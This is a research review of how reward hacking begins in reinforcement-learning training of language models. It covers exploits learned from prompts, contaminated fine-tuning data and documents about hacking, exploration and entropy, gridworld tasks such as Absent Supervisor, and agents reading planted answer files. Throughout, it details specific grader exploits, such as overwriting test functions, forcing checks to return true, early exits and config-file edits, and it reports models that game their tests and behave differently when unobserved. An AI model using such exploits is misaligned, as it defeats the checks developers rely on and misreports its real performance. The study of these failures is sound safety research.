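Long tasks make it harder to measure exploration by counting rollouts, because a policy can search for an exploit within a single rollout. *BenchShield* (2026) examined 314 runs of AI agents that hacked benchmark tasks. The median first attempt came 60 per cent of the way through the run, and the median first success came at 76 per cent. These runs tested finished agents rather than training them, but the results suggest that longer rollouts in training could lead to the first exploit sooner, even if the number of rollouts stays the same.

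## Exploits supplied by prompts, documents and earlier training

If a policy has to find its first exploit by chance, telling it about the exploit should remove most of the wait. Researchers have tried this by describing exploits in prompts, fine-tuning models on example hacks, and training models on documents about hacking. Each method has produced hacking where ordinary reinforcement learning produced little or none. But no method works on every model, and policies that learned from documents still seem to have needed a good deal of exploration.

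### Clues in the problem statement

The least direct method is to leave clues. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* used about 750 problems with 26 types of exploit, a smaller version of the problem set in EleutherAI's later work on early exploits. The researchers wrote the hints to look like specifications, logs or error messages.

The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters and tried many variations, including several attempts per problem with feedback and different mixes of exploit types. In one run, the gap between the rewards from the flawed and secure graders grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Even this slow growth overstates the hacking, because many of the programs that caused the gap were honest attempts with bugs that the flawed grader missed. Hacking grew faster only when the researchers asked for it in the prompt, and they judged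 such a prompt too unlike real coding training to build a study on.

This is surprising given the `run_tests()` experiments, where Qwen3-4B learned to hack within about 100 steps without any clue. The number of loopholes may explain the difference. Overwriting `run_tests()` worked on every problem, so each success reinforced a habit that would earn reward on all the others. If EleutherAI's 26 loophole types were spread evenly, each exploit would work on only one problem in 26. The policy would have to learn either 26 habits or a general tendency to look for flaws. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen3 models don't readily transfer such a tendency from one problem to another.

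The researchers then fine-tuned four models on 371 examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20b each found about 35 per cent of the new ones. When it didn't, GPT-OSS-20b still hacked in about 25 per cent of cases, but Qwen3-32B did so in under 5 per cent. Fine-tuning mostly made the models more reliable at exploits they could already find on request.

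The two models could therefore find exploits about equally well, but Qwen3 was much less likely to use them. How often an exploit appears at the start of training depends on both the model's ability to find it and its tendency to use it. EleutherAI's researchers speculate that Qwen3's lower tendency to use exploits also explains why it learned slowly during reinforcement learning.

### Hacks in the fine-tuning data

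A policy can also pick up an exploit from accidentally contaminated fine-tuning data. *Countdown-Code* tests this with an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine numbers such as 6, 83, 96 and 10, using each once, into an expression that equals a target such as 57. The model receives and returns two Python files, one for its answer and one with the function that checks it. It can cheat by rewriting the check to always return "true", or by changing the target or the numbers in the answer file. The training reward depends on the check. A separate program, not used in training, tests whether the expression solves the original puzzle.

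The researchers first trained eight models with GRPO, without prior fine-tuning. Only Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to cheat, although the prompt showed all eight the checking function and asked them to return it with their answer. After training, Qwen2.5-3B cheated on about 60 per cent of puzzles, always by changing the target. In one example, it fails to reach 57, its output raises the possibility of an error in the puzzle, and it then calculates 96 + 83 + 6 − 10 = 175 and changes the target to 175. This looks more like the accidental early exploits in EleutherAI's later work than a plan to fool a grader.

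The researchers then fine-tuned the resistant models on worked answers from OpenAI's o4-mini. They collected about 16,000 answers and, as is common, kept only those that passed the check, which left 15,599. But o4-mini had sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution, and those answers passed too. About 190 of the answers kept, or 1.2 per cent, were hacks.

The fine-tuned models hardly ever cheated when reinforcement learning began. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B learned to cheat within 100 steps, and Qwen2.5-7B eventually cheated on 96.3 per cent of puzzles. It almost always rewrote the checking function, so it seems to have learned a particular exploit from the examples as well as a readiness to cheat. Llama 3.1 8B never learned to cheat, and Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20 per cent. When the researchers removed the hacks from the data for Qwen2.5-7B and repeated the training,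 hacking stayed near zero.

Although 1.2 per cent is a small share of a dataset, it is a high starting hack rate for reinforcement learning. If a fine-tuned policy reproduced that rate exactly, it would start out hacking about 13 times as often as Qwen3-4B does in the `run_tests()` environment. With 32 prompts per step and 8 rollouts per prompt, the average step would contain about three hacks and only about one step in 22 would contain none, so the policy would hardly need to explore to find the exploit.

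To see how much the share of hacks matters, the researchers built smaller datasets of 2,000 examples and replaced honest answers with hacks. The table shows roughly where the hack rate levelled off during reinforcement learning.

| Model | 5% hacks (100 examples) | 10% or 20% hacks (200 or 400 examples) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 80% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 40% | 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19% | 45–52% |

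In all three models, hacking began latest when the dataset had the smallest share of hacks. The share also seems to matter more than the number of examples. The original dataset gave Llama 3.2 3B nearly twice as many hacks as the 5 per cent dataset, yet the model hacked less than 20 per cent of the time after the original dataset and about 80 per cent after the 5 per cent one. The original dataset also contained about eight times as many honest solutions, which probably competed more strongly with the hacks. Competition from honest solutions could also explain why Qwen2.5-3B hacked less after fine-tuning with 5 per cent hacks than after reinforcement learning alone.

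### Temperature after training

*Countdown-Code* also reports how often two trained models cheated at different sampling temperatures. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B cheated on 96.3 per cent of puzzles under greedy decoding (a temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most likely token) and on 85.0 per cent at a temperature of 1. For Qwen2.5-3B, which learned by reinforcement learning alone, the rates were 60.7 and 60.0 per cent. The researchers varied the temperature only after training, so these results don't show whether temperature affects the onset of cheating.

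The researchers interpret the drop in the larger model as mode collapse, in which the policy concentrates its probability on a single hack. The evidence only partly supports this, because a fully collapsed policy would behave the same at both temperatures. At a temperature of 1, about 15 per cent of the larger model's answers were not successful hacks. Some may have been legitimate solutions, and others may have been hacks that failed because of random token choices.

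Greedy decoding also exaggerates how often a policy shows its most likely behaviour. Suppose a single token decides whether the policy hacks or makes an honest attempt. Greedy decoding always produces the hack if its probability is 85 per cent and never produces it if its probability is 15 per cent. A developer who tests checkpoints only at a temperature of 0 could therefore miss an exploit while it is still becoming more common, when catching it would help most.

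### Exploits described in the prompt

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic supplied exploits more directly in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), which used coding environments from the company's production training. In one setting, the prompt described the exploits. In the other, the researchers first trained the model on synthetic documents that described them. Supplying the exploits was a way to get models that hacked, which the researchers needed to study the effects of hacking on other behavior. Their main finding was that models that learned to hack also misbehaved in unrelated tests.

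Outsiders have no access to Claude's weights or Anthropic's environments, so Golechha and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute rebuilt the experiment with the open models Olmo 3 (7 and 32 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (20 and 120 billion). The tasks were competitive programming problems, filtered until Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5 per cent of them. The environment had the same three loopholes as Beigi and colleagues' environment: the always-equal object, the early exit and the configuration file.

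In the prompted runs, the system prompt described the exploits and told the model not to use them. All four models still learned to hack under most settings of the KL penalty, and they learned faster when the penalty was weaker. For the larger Olmo model, detailed English descriptions of the exploits led to hacking more consistently than code or subtle hints did, which fits EleutherAI's failure with clues.

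In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues ran both of Anthropic's methods on four other open models: Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and 14B, Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each model trained for 500 GRPO steps on 1,461 hard programming problems, at a temperature of 1. An answer counted as a hack only if its code contained one of the three exploits, passed the flawed grader and failed a strict one.

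Their system prompt described all three exploits and came in five versions, ranging from a request to hack to a statement that only dangerously misaligned AIs would do so. In every model, the pass rate rose under the flawed grader but stayed near zero under the strict one. Almost all the passing answers were hacks, mainly early exits, which take a single line of code and are therefore probably the easiest exploit for a policy to repeat. Forbidding hacking delayed it and reduced it modestly but did not prevent it. In a similar test on the smaller Olmo model, Golechha and colleagues also found that hacking began earliest when the prompt requested it and latest when the prompt didn't.

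The model knows the same exploits under every version of the prompt, and only its willingness to use them changes. The delay under a prohibition is therefore what we would expect if the model starts out hacking less often. The reward doesn't depend on whether the model followed the instruction, so training reinforces any successful hack it still tries.

A model may stop using an exploit that it learned from a prompt once the prompt no longer describes it. In one *Countdown-Code* experiment, the training prompt explained that the model could override the checking function. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B cheated on nearly every puzzle when the prompt included this explanation, and almost never after the researchers removed it.

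### Documents about hacking

Training on documents puts knowledge of reward hacking into the model's weights. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, a preliminary Anthropic study by Hu, Wright and colleagues, used two sets of documents that discuss hacking without demonstrating it. One set described a fictional Claude that often hacks, and the other a Claude that never does. The researchers then gave the models light reinforcement learning that rewarded only the format of their answers.

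A further experiment tested a Haiku model, from one of Anthropic's smaller model lines, on simple Python problems. The prompt included the grading code, with comments explaining that an answer could overwrite the test function. The model tried this in 0.02 per cent of cases without training on the documents, 0.09 per cent after training on those about a hacking Claude, and 0.01 per cent after training on the other set. Only the model trained on the hacking documents succeeded, in 0.03 per cent of cases.

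Every version of the model had the loophole in its prompt, so the documents mainly changed how often it tried the exploit. Raising that rate from 0.02 to 0.09 per cent shortens the wait for a first attempt as much as sampling four and a half times as many rollouts would. At 256 rollouts per step, the average wait falls from about 20 steps to about 4. Qwen3-4B also started at 0.09 per cent in the `run_tests()` environment, where researchers had supplied no documents.

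More realistic post-training brought these attempts back to zero or close to it, but some influence may have survived. In another experiment, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on the documents and then gave them supervised training, which left very little reward-seeking behaviour. They then trained the models in a toy environment that encouraged hacking. All of them hacked more, and those trained on the hacking documents became much more reward-seeking than the others.

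#### Reinforcement learning after the documents

Golechha and colleagues trained their four models on about 70,000 synthetic documents about reward hacking, written as news articles, research papers and blog posts. They consider this realistic because such documents could easily end up in a developer's pretraining data and may already have. When asked general questions about reward hacking, the trained models named the specific exploits in 25 to 30 per cent of answers, compared with 0 to 7 per cent for the original models. Without a hint, the trained models almost never hacked vulnerable coding tasks, but the original models never did.

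The researchers then ran reinforcement learning twice per model, with no mention of the exploits in the prompt. Both Olmo models learned to hack in both runs, and neither GPT-OSS model did. When the researchers combined the documents with the prompt descriptions, all four models learned to hack. The researchers had trained the Olmo models on the documents before any post-training, whereas the GPT-OSS models had already been through OpenAI's post-training. The difference in results could come from the models themselves or from the order of training.

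The Olmo models did not learn the exploits from documents alone with the settings used in the prompted runs. Golechha and colleagues had to encourage exploration with larger GRPO groups and a higher upper clipping limit. The higher limit lets a rare exploit grow faster once it appears. A token with a probability of 1 per cent needs at least 21 or 22 updates to reach 50 per cent with a limit of 1.2, and about 10 with a limit of 1.5. The researchers describe the two changes together, so we can't tell which one mattered more.

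Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues also used larger groups after training on documents, with 32 rollouts per prompt instead of 16. They generated 49,152 documents from seven facts about reward hacking, three of which describe the exploits, and left hacking terms out of the instruction tuning that followed. All four models then learned to hack under a prompt that didn't mention reward hacking. Gemma and Llama favoured the early exit, while the larger Qwen model favoured the configuration file. The smaller Qwen model took up the early exit later and used it less often. In the prompted runs, where every model was given the same descriptions, the early exit dominated.

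It is less clear that the documents were necessary. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues trained versions of two models with reinforcement learning but no documents, then tested whether other models copied hacks from their code. The other models almost never did, which suggests that the code contained few hacks, but the test did not directly measure hacking during training. In experiments by Beigi and colleagues, one of the same two models, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, learned to use these three loopholes without documents or hints, so it must have learned enough about Python's testing tools from its ordinary training.

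### Knowledge and sampling noise

Knowledge of an exploit can raise its frequency by a much larger factor than a developer would plausibly increase the number of rollouts. If a policy produces an exploit once in ten million rollouts, the first one takes about 39,000 steps on average at 256 rollouts per step. With four times as many rollouts per step, it would still take nearly 10,000 steps. A sentence in the prompt, or a few hundred examples in the fine-tuning data, might raise the frequency to one in a thousand or more.

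Many exploits also need only ordinary programming knowledge. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes early training runs in which coding agents retrieved fixes from a project's Git history or found copies of the required code elsewhere in the environment. A model that can use version control already knows how to retrieve a fix from Git history.

A stronger model, which knows more about software and testing, may therefore need very little exploration to find an exploit, but this is an inference. None of these experiments varied a model's ability while holding everything else constant, and comparisons between existing models are mixed. EleutherAI found that Llama models were much worse than Qwen models at finding exploits even when asked to, and that Qwen3-4B missed many types of exploit. But Qwen2.5-3B learned to cheat in *Countdown-Code* without help while Qwen2.5-7B did not, and the 120-billion-parameter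 GPT-OSS model failed to learn from documents that were enough for a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model.

Finding an exploit early doesn't guarantee that hacking starts early, because a stronger model also solves more problems honestly. Golechha and colleagues got consistent hacking, especially from their more capable models, only after moving to much harder problems. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues also used problems that their models could rarely solve, so the supplied exploits were almost the only way to earn reward. A strong model trained on problems within its ability might find an exploit in the first few steps and still take a long time to adopt it.

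A direct test would train the same model on the same problems with and without the documents, at two group sizes, and record the onset in several runs of each combination. If knowledge matters more than sampling, the documents should move the onset much further than the group size does. Group size should also make less difference with the documents than without them.

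## Exploits found at once and never left

In the experiments so far, exploration mattered because the exploit was rare. If a policy settles on an exploit early and the intended solution is rare, more exploration should help it escape, provided the intended solution earns more reward. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (June 2026) trained language models on simple grid puzzles. The models got stuck on exploits, which Çağatan and Zhao attributed to the models never trying anything better. But in the two tasks with a deliberate loophole, leaving the exploit would have earned little or no extra reward, so a lack of exploration is only part of the explanation.

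### Boat Race and Absent Supervisor

Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind designed the puzzles in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). An agent moves one cell at a time in four directions and loses 1 point for each move. It trains on the observed reward and never receives the hidden reward, which measures what the designers wanted.

In Boat Race, the agent is supposed to drive clockwise laps around a track. It earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction and loses 1 point for every move. The hidden reward counts clockwise movement minus anticlockwise movement. An agent can exploit this by repeatedly stepping onto an arrow tile and back off, which gains 1 point every two moves without making progress around the track. The puzzle is a simplified version of a problem with the boat-racing game CoastRunners that OpenAI's *faulty reward functions* describes.

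In Absent Supervisor, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal, and the shortest route crosses a yellow tile. A supervisor is present in half of the episodes, and the agent loses 30 points for crossing the tile only in those episodes. The agent can see whether the supervisor is there. The hidden reward subtracts 30 points for crossing in every episode, because the designers want the agent to take the longer route even when the supervisor is absent.

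Çağatan and Zhao turned the grids into text. At each move, the prompt shows the current grid, the agent's symbol, the four possible moves and the last two steps. It doesn't mention the goal or the rewards. The model writes out its reasoning and chooses a move. An episode lasts up to 50 moves, and the whole episode is one rollout.

### Results of training

The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, using GRPO with four rollouts per group. All four models did badly before training. On Boat Race, their observed rewards were between −24 and −36, meaning they entered an arrow tile in the right direction only five to nine times in 50 moves. On Absent Supervisor, the smallest model never reached the goal in 50 test episodes. The exploits therefore emerged during training, but the policies settled on them quickly.

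| Task | Model | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat Race | 7B and 14B | about 22 | about 0 |
| Absent Supervisor | 7B, two of three runs | about 25 | about 10 |
| Absent Supervisor | 14B | about 40 | about 25 |

An agent that drives laps in Boat Race can get a hidden reward of nearly 50. The two smaller models also settled on stepping back and forth, and on Absent Supervisor their hidden reward stayed near zero. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to the models' initial competence. A language model can read the grid and head for the nearest reward, so it soon finds a strategy that earns reward and stops trying others. An agent that starts with random moves has no such preference.

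### Attempts to fix it

The researchers tried four changes, none of which stopped the exploits:

- **Finer credit assignment.** GRPO gives every move in an episode the same advantage. A variant called GiGPO also compares moves that different rollouts made from the same position. On Absent Supervisor and a third task, Island Navigation, it led to the same behaviour as GRPO.
- **A prompt that encourages exploration.** On Absent Supervisor, the prompt told the model to value gathering information and to ask whether the obvious move was really the best. The model explored more at first, but after it came across the shortcut, it settled on the same policy as before. The prompt delayed this without preventing it.
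- **A longer history.** The researchers showed the model its last ten steps instead of two, hoping that it would notice repetitive behaviour. They report this test for Absent Supervisor, where the exploit isn't repetitive. Boat Race would have been a more natural place for it.
- **An entropy bonus.** With a coefficient of 0.01, the models settled on the same strategies in every task that had gone wrong. With a coefficient of 0.1, they wrote incoherent text and training broke down.

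The entropy experiments are the most direct test of exploration, but the researchers show no training curves for them and don't report whether the smaller bonus changed how often the models tried different moves. A bonus that delayed an exploit by a few steps would have looked the same as one that had no effect. The researchers also tried no bonus between 0.01 and 0.1.

The smaller bonus may have had little effect on the moves. A response can run to 2,048 tokens, most of them reasoning, so a policy can earn an entropy bonus by varying its wording while still making the same move. Leike and colleagues successfully trained one of their agents, which was not a language model, with starting coefficients between 0.01 and 0.1, but that agent's entropy covered only four moves. A language model's entropy covers its whole vocabulary, most of which makes no sense at any given point, so a large bonus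 can ruin the text before it produces a different route.

Çağatan and Zhao similarly conclude that the policy needs to commit to a different route over many moves, which random variation in individual tokens doesn't provide. Small changes could still add up, since an entropy bonus that doubled the frequency of unusual moves would make a route that needs four of them in a row 16 times as common.

The researchers don't report trying larger groups or a higher training temperature. With four rollouts per group, a route that the policy takes 1 per cent of the time appears in 3.9 per cent of groups. With 16, it would appear in 15 per cent. Their results therefore rule out only some ways of increasing exploration.

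### Rewards that favour the exploit

More exploration would probably not have fixed Boat Race, because driving laps earns the same reward as the exploit, according to Leike and colleagues. Stepping back and forth for 50 moves earns at most 25 points. The trained models scored 22, which means they entered an arrow tile 24 times out of a possible 25.

Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much larger model that the researchers tested without further training, drove almost perfect laps, with a hidden reward of 48.4 but an observed reward of only 24.1. Its observed reward differed from that of the smaller models' exploit by less than one arrow tile per episode, so a wrong turn or two would erase the difference. The researchers list the maximum observed reward as about 50, but that estimate comes from the original version, in which episodes lasted 100 moves.

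GRPO would reinforce even a small lead if it were reliable. In a group with one rollout at 24 and three at 22, the better one gets an advantage of 1.73, the largest possible in a group of four. But a policy that has just started to drive laps will make mistakes, and each wasted move lowers the score by 1.5 points on average. Stepping back and forth is easier to do without mistakes. Once the policy can do both perfectly, they earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't favor switching.

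The researchers describe laps as the best strategy and say the policy never samples them. They also suggest that GRPO can't distinguish an agent that completes most of a lap from one that exploits the reward from the start. But finer credit assignment wouldn't help, because entering an arrow tile earns 3 points in both cases. Leike and colleagues attribute the problem to the reward function, which is not "potential shaped". A potential-shaped reward gives each position a value and rewards the agent for the change in value, so moving backwards cancels the reward for moving forwards. If the agent lost the 3 points it had just earned when it stepped back off an arrow tile, the exploit would lose points on every cycle.

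When two behaviours earn the same reward, the policy's starting preference largely decides between them. The prompt gave the models no reason to prefer laps. When the researchers told Qwen3-235B-Instruct, the version of the large model without extended reasoning, to complete laps, its hidden reward rose from −9 to 22. They didn't train a model with this instruction, so we don't know whether the model would have kept driving laps during reinforcement learning.

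In Absent Supervisor, the observed reward actually favours the exploit when the supervisor is away, because the intended route is longer and every extra move costs a point. When the supervisor is present, the intended route is much better. The results suggest that the models differed in how much of this they learned:

- The 7-billion-parameter model's rewards fit a policy that always crosses the tile. If its route takes ten moves, it earns 40 points without the supervisor and 10 with the supervisor, an average of 25, and its hidden reward is always 10. This policy missed a route that would have earned much more whenever the supervisor was present.
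- The 14-billion-parameter model must usually have avoided the tile when the supervisor was present. A policy that always crossed it would lose an average of 15 points per episode and could not reach an observed reward of 40. The 15-point gap between its observed and hidden rewards is what we would expect if it crossed the tile in every unsupervised episode.

The larger model therefore seems to have found the safe route and used it only when the reward made it worthwhile. Çağatan and Zhao say that it settled on the exploit before discovering this kind of policy. Their numbers suggest otherwise, but these are approximate and come from runs that they stopped before training had fully converged.

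### A task where exploration could help

Island Navigation is a better test, because the intended behaviour earns far more than the alternative. The agent has to reach a goal on an island without stepping into the water. Reaching the goal earns 50 points and each move subtracts 1, so the shortest route earns 46. Entering the water ends the episode, but in the code for DeepMind's *ai safety gridworlds*, the 50-point penalty for doing so applies only to the hidden reward. An agent that walks into the water after three moves therefore gets an observed reward of −3, while one that wanders for 50 moves gets −50.

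Çağatan and Zhao found that the three smaller models learned to head for the water. The models' reasoning misidentified water as the goal, and GRPO reinforced the mistake because a short failure scores higher than a long one. In a group with three rollouts at −50 and one at −3, the rollout at −3, which ends in the water, gets an advantage of 1.73 even though it failed the task.

The policies already behaved much like this before training. The untrained models averaged between −2 and −8 points, so they were ending most episodes within a few moves, almost certainly in the water. After training, one of the three runs of the 14-billion-parameter model reached the goal and earned about 45 points. The others didn't do so reliably, and the researchers are cautious about crediting the larger size.

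A policy that moved at random would have found the goal quickly. It would have a 1 in 256 chance of taking any particular four-move route in an episode. The settings suggest 64 episodes per training step (16 prompts with four rollouts each), so it would take a given shortest route about once every four steps. The language models failed over a much longer run, which supports the explanation that their initial preferences kept them from trying other routes.

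Dividing by the standard deviation also makes it harder to escape. Suppose three rollouts in a group reach the water in two moves and one takes three. Their rewards are −2, −2, −2 and −3, and the slowest rollout gets an advantage of −1.73. A group in which one rollout finds the goal has advantages of the same size, even though the difference in reward is nearly 50 times as large. When only one group in 16 finds the goal, the other 15 can still produce updates that train the policy to reach the water a little faster.

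#### Agents that explored more

In 2017, Leike and colleagues trained two agents, both small neural networks, from scratch on the same gridworld tasks. Rainbow, which estimates the value of each move, began by moving entirely at random and gradually reduced the share of random moves to 1 per cent over 900,000 steps. A2C, which adjusts a policy directly as GRPO does, had an entropy bonus.

| Task | Observed reward for intended behaviour, compared with the alternative | 2017 agents | Qwen2.5 models |
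|---|---|---|---|
| Boat Race | About the same | Stepped back and forth | Stepped back and forth |
| Absent Supervisor, supervisor away | Lower | Took the shortcut | Took the shortcut |
| Island Navigation | Much higher | Reached the goal | Mostly entered the water |

Extra exploration made a difference only where the intended behaviour earned more reward. The 2017 agents entered the water more than 100 times while learning, but they learned to reach the goal.

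The comparison is not controlled, because the 2017 agents differed from the language models in almost every way, including the algorithm and the amount of training. Leike and colleagues also discarded the worst quarter of their runs, partly because A2C's entropy sometimes collapsed, and some of the discarded runs may have been stuck. Still, the pattern matches the prediction from the earlier arithmetic.

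### Repeating an exploit from memory

A language model can also get stuck within a single episode, without any training. When Çağatan and Zhao tested OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on Boat Race, it started stepping between two cells after about step 36 of one episode. It noted in its reasoning that it had been going back and forth, but continued to do so.

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) studied this over longer periods in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*. In their test, Hack-Verifiable TextArena, models play text games with access to a simulated file system. The researchers planted exploits in it, such as a file containing the answer, so that a program can detect when a model uses one. In one experiment, models played ten games of Wordle, which involves guessing a five-letter word, in a row with full memory of earlier games. The exploit was the file with the answer.

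The researchers ran 20 such sequences for each of five models. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often played several games before their first hack, and then almost always hacked again. Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5 never hacked in this experiment.

Some of the repetition could come from differences between runs. If half the runs always hacked and half never did, a hack in one game would predict a hack in the next without causing it. But this doesn't explain why a run would start hacking late and then continue. A run with a fixed 20 per cent chance of hacking in each game would first hack in about the fifth game, on average, and would still hack in only about one game in five afterwards. The models seem to have learned something from the first hack, most likely where to find the answer and that the hack worked. In one example, Gemini recalled in its reasoning a file it had decrypted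 in the previous game and considered trying the same approach again.

It is less clear that the first hack was deliberate. The prompt mentioned the file system and did not forbid looking around, and the program counts opening the answer file as a hack. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that a model might open it out of curiosity, but give examples of models recognising in their reasoning that they were cheating.

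Hacking also became less common as the answer became harder to find. In a separate Wordle experiment, the researchers hid the answer at six levels of difficulty, from a file whose location appeared in the prompt to an encrypted file among many others. Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5 hacked in every run when the prompt gave the location, and in none at the other levels. These models used the answer when told where it was but didn't search for it, though they may also have interpreted the prompt as permission to use it.

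#### Why this differs from reinforcement learning

In the Wordle experiment, the model's weights stayed the same. It repeated the hack because the record of its earlier success was still in its context. In a new conversation, without that record, the model is as likely to hack as it was at the beginning. But a policy that reinforcement learning has trained to use an exploit keeps using it in new conversations, so a developer has to go back to an earlier checkpoint or train the behaviour away.

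One success can also change a model's behaviour much more through its context than through a weight update. Clipping makes a rare token's probability grow gradually over many GRPO updates, but a model that reads in its context that a file contains the answer can go straight to that file in the next game. It can repeat the hack without any comparison with other rollouts, even if every other run is using the same hack.

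In reinforcement learning, parallel rollouts all train the same policy, so a discovery in one affects every later rollout, whereas the 20 Wordle sequences shared no memory and couldn't learn from each other. Each model's chance of finding the file depended on how many games it played in its own sequence. Longer sequences should therefore lead to more discoveries, but running more sequences at once would not make any one of them more likely to hack.

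The two processes could combine if developers trained a model on rollouts that each span several games. A model that found the answer file in the third game of a rollout could easily win the remaining seven, and the rollout's total reward would probably be higher than the others in its group. GRPO would then reinforce every token in the rollout, including those the model used to search the file system before it found anything. This could make the model more likely to search for exploits, even in games where the answer is somewhere else. Roth and colleagues did not train any models, so they did not test this.

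## Entropy during training and the timing of exploits

A policy that narrows before it has tried an exploit should adopt the exploit late or never. Nobody seems to have published a direct test of this prediction, which would train policies at several levels of entropy in a coding environment with a known loophole and record when hacking takes over. Deng and colleagues varied the model, prompt order, number of rollouts and learning rate across 325 runs, but used the same sampling temperature throughout. Çağatan and Zhao added an entropy bonus in their gridworld experiments but compared only the policies' final behaviour. The remaining evidence is indirect and comes mostly from training logs that track entropy and reward but not hacking.

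### Entropy that rises again

Entropy can rise again after it falls during training. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (Li, Im and Li, 2026) trained models with GRPO and GiGPO on AlfWorld, a text game of household chores, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. Entropy fell at first, rose sharply, and then kept falling and rising.

They attribute the first fall in entropy to the policy learning the action format. The policy quickly learns to write valid actions, which moves probability from many malformed responses to a few valid ones. The valid rollouts then have similar internal representations, so an update that makes a failed rollout less likely also makes similar successful ones less likely. This flattens the policy's distribution, and entropy rises. As the rollouts become more varied, updates to one affect the others less, so successful rollouts regain probability until they are alike again.

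Li and colleagues show that the average log-likelihood of a group's rollouts changes in proportion to $\sum_j A_j c_j$, where $c_j$ measures how closely the gradient of rollout $j$ aligns with those of the whole group. With pass/fail rewards and $K$ passes among $G$ rollouts, this sum simplifies to

$$\sqrt{K(G-K)}\,\big(\bar c_{\text{pass}}-\bar c_{\text{fail}}\big)$$

The average rollout therefore becomes less likely whenever the failures resemble the group more than the successes do. This is probably the case when a rare exploit has just earned its first reward, since most of the other rollouts in the group are failed honest attempts. If so, an exploit could raise entropy when it starts to spread, which fits Hao and colleagues' finding that rewarding an unlikely token raises entropy.

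Reward often stalled or fell while entropy was rising. In samples of 1,024 rollouts per checkpoint, the policies also repeated more sentences and more often chose product attributes that weren't on the page. A higher-entropy policy samples unusual actions more often, which should help it find exploits, but it also makes more mistakes in multi-step exploits. Li and colleagues did not measure hacking, so we can't tell from their runs which effect is larger. If the sampling argument is right, new exploits should mostly appear while entropy is high and spread while it is falling.

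### Correlations between entropy and reward

In *RC-GRPO*, Zhong, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on tasks that require several rounds of tool calls. Their method first fine-tunes the model on examples labeled as successes or failures. During reinforcement learning, it puts randomly chosen labels in the prompts so that the rollouts in a group differ in quality. To check whether the method worked simply by adding randomness, they calculated the correlation between entropy and training reward over the steps of four runs.

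| Fine-tuning examples | Reinforcement learning | Entropy, first and last 70 steps | Correlation with reward | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes and failures | With labels | 0.079, 0.037 | −0.15 | 85.00% |
| Successes and failures | Plain GRPO | 0.029, 0.066 | +0.49 | 73.75% |
| Successes only | Plain GRPO | 0.037, 0.216 | +0.06 | 48.75% |
| Successes only | With labels | 0.104, 0.317 | +0.09 | 46.25% |

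The two plain GRPO runs don't clearly show that entropy helps. The correlation between entropy and reward was +0.49 in one run and close to zero in the other. Entropy more than doubled in the run with +0.49, and if reward also rose during that run, the two would correlate even if neither affected the other.

The significance tests also treat every training step as an independent observation, although the policy barely changes from one step to the next. If only every tenth step counted as independent, a run of 350 steps would give 35 observations, and a correlation would need a magnitude above about 0.33 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. The correlation of −0.15 would then be far from significant.

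Across the four runs, lower entropy at the end always went with higher accuracy, the opposite of what the +0.49 suggests. The fine-tuning data probably explains most of this, because the two runs that started from mixed examples had both lower entropy and much higher accuracy.

None of these results involve reward hacking. The reward required the right final state and all the necessary tool calls, and the researchers planted no loophole. In an environment with a loophole, reward would include what the policy earned by cheating, so a positive correlation between entropy and reward could mean that entropy helped the policy find solutions, exploits or both.

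### One project's sequence of failures

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a book about training on a small number of GPUs, describes reward gaming and entropy collapse in the same project. Verma trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to answer questions with a search tool. One version of the reward gave points for a correct answer and for using the retrieved text, and subtracted points for excessive, repeated or malformed searches. A response with a wrong answer could still earn points for using the retrieved text and avoid the search penalties.

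By step 1,000, the training score was about 0.50, but accuracy on held-out questions had dropped from about 26.8 per cent at step 500 to 19.9 per cent. Many of Verma's early scores came from tests with only about 36 questions per dataset, so part of the drop may be noise. At step 1,302 the run broke down as responses became too long. Verma doubled the length limit, and the run broke down again at step 1,416.

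The book describes the entropy problems as a sequence of five versions:

1. In the first, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps, rollouts became alike and learning stalled.
2. The second and third added entropy bonuses, which either failed to stop the fall or pushed the policy into incoherent text.
3. The fourth raised the upper clipping limit, which only delayed the collapse.
4. The fifth limited updates on the tokens where high probability and high advantage most strongly coincided. Entropy settled near 0.73 and drifted down to about 0.64 by step 750, while accuracy on simple questions improved.

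Verma's timeline of the gamed run includes neither a version number nor entropy figures, so it doesn't show whether the policy was exploring widely or narrowly when the gaming began. The chapter on reward gaming comes before the chapters on entropy, but this doesn't mean that gaming came first in training.

Verma's ablations, which removed one part of the final design at a time, are more useful. The final design rewarded good search behaviour only to the extent that the answer was correct. Without this condition, training continued but results got worse. This suggests that controlling entropy doesn't protect a policy from a reward function that rewards wrong answers. The evidence is thin, though, because the results table reports outcomes but not entropy.

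### Which causes which

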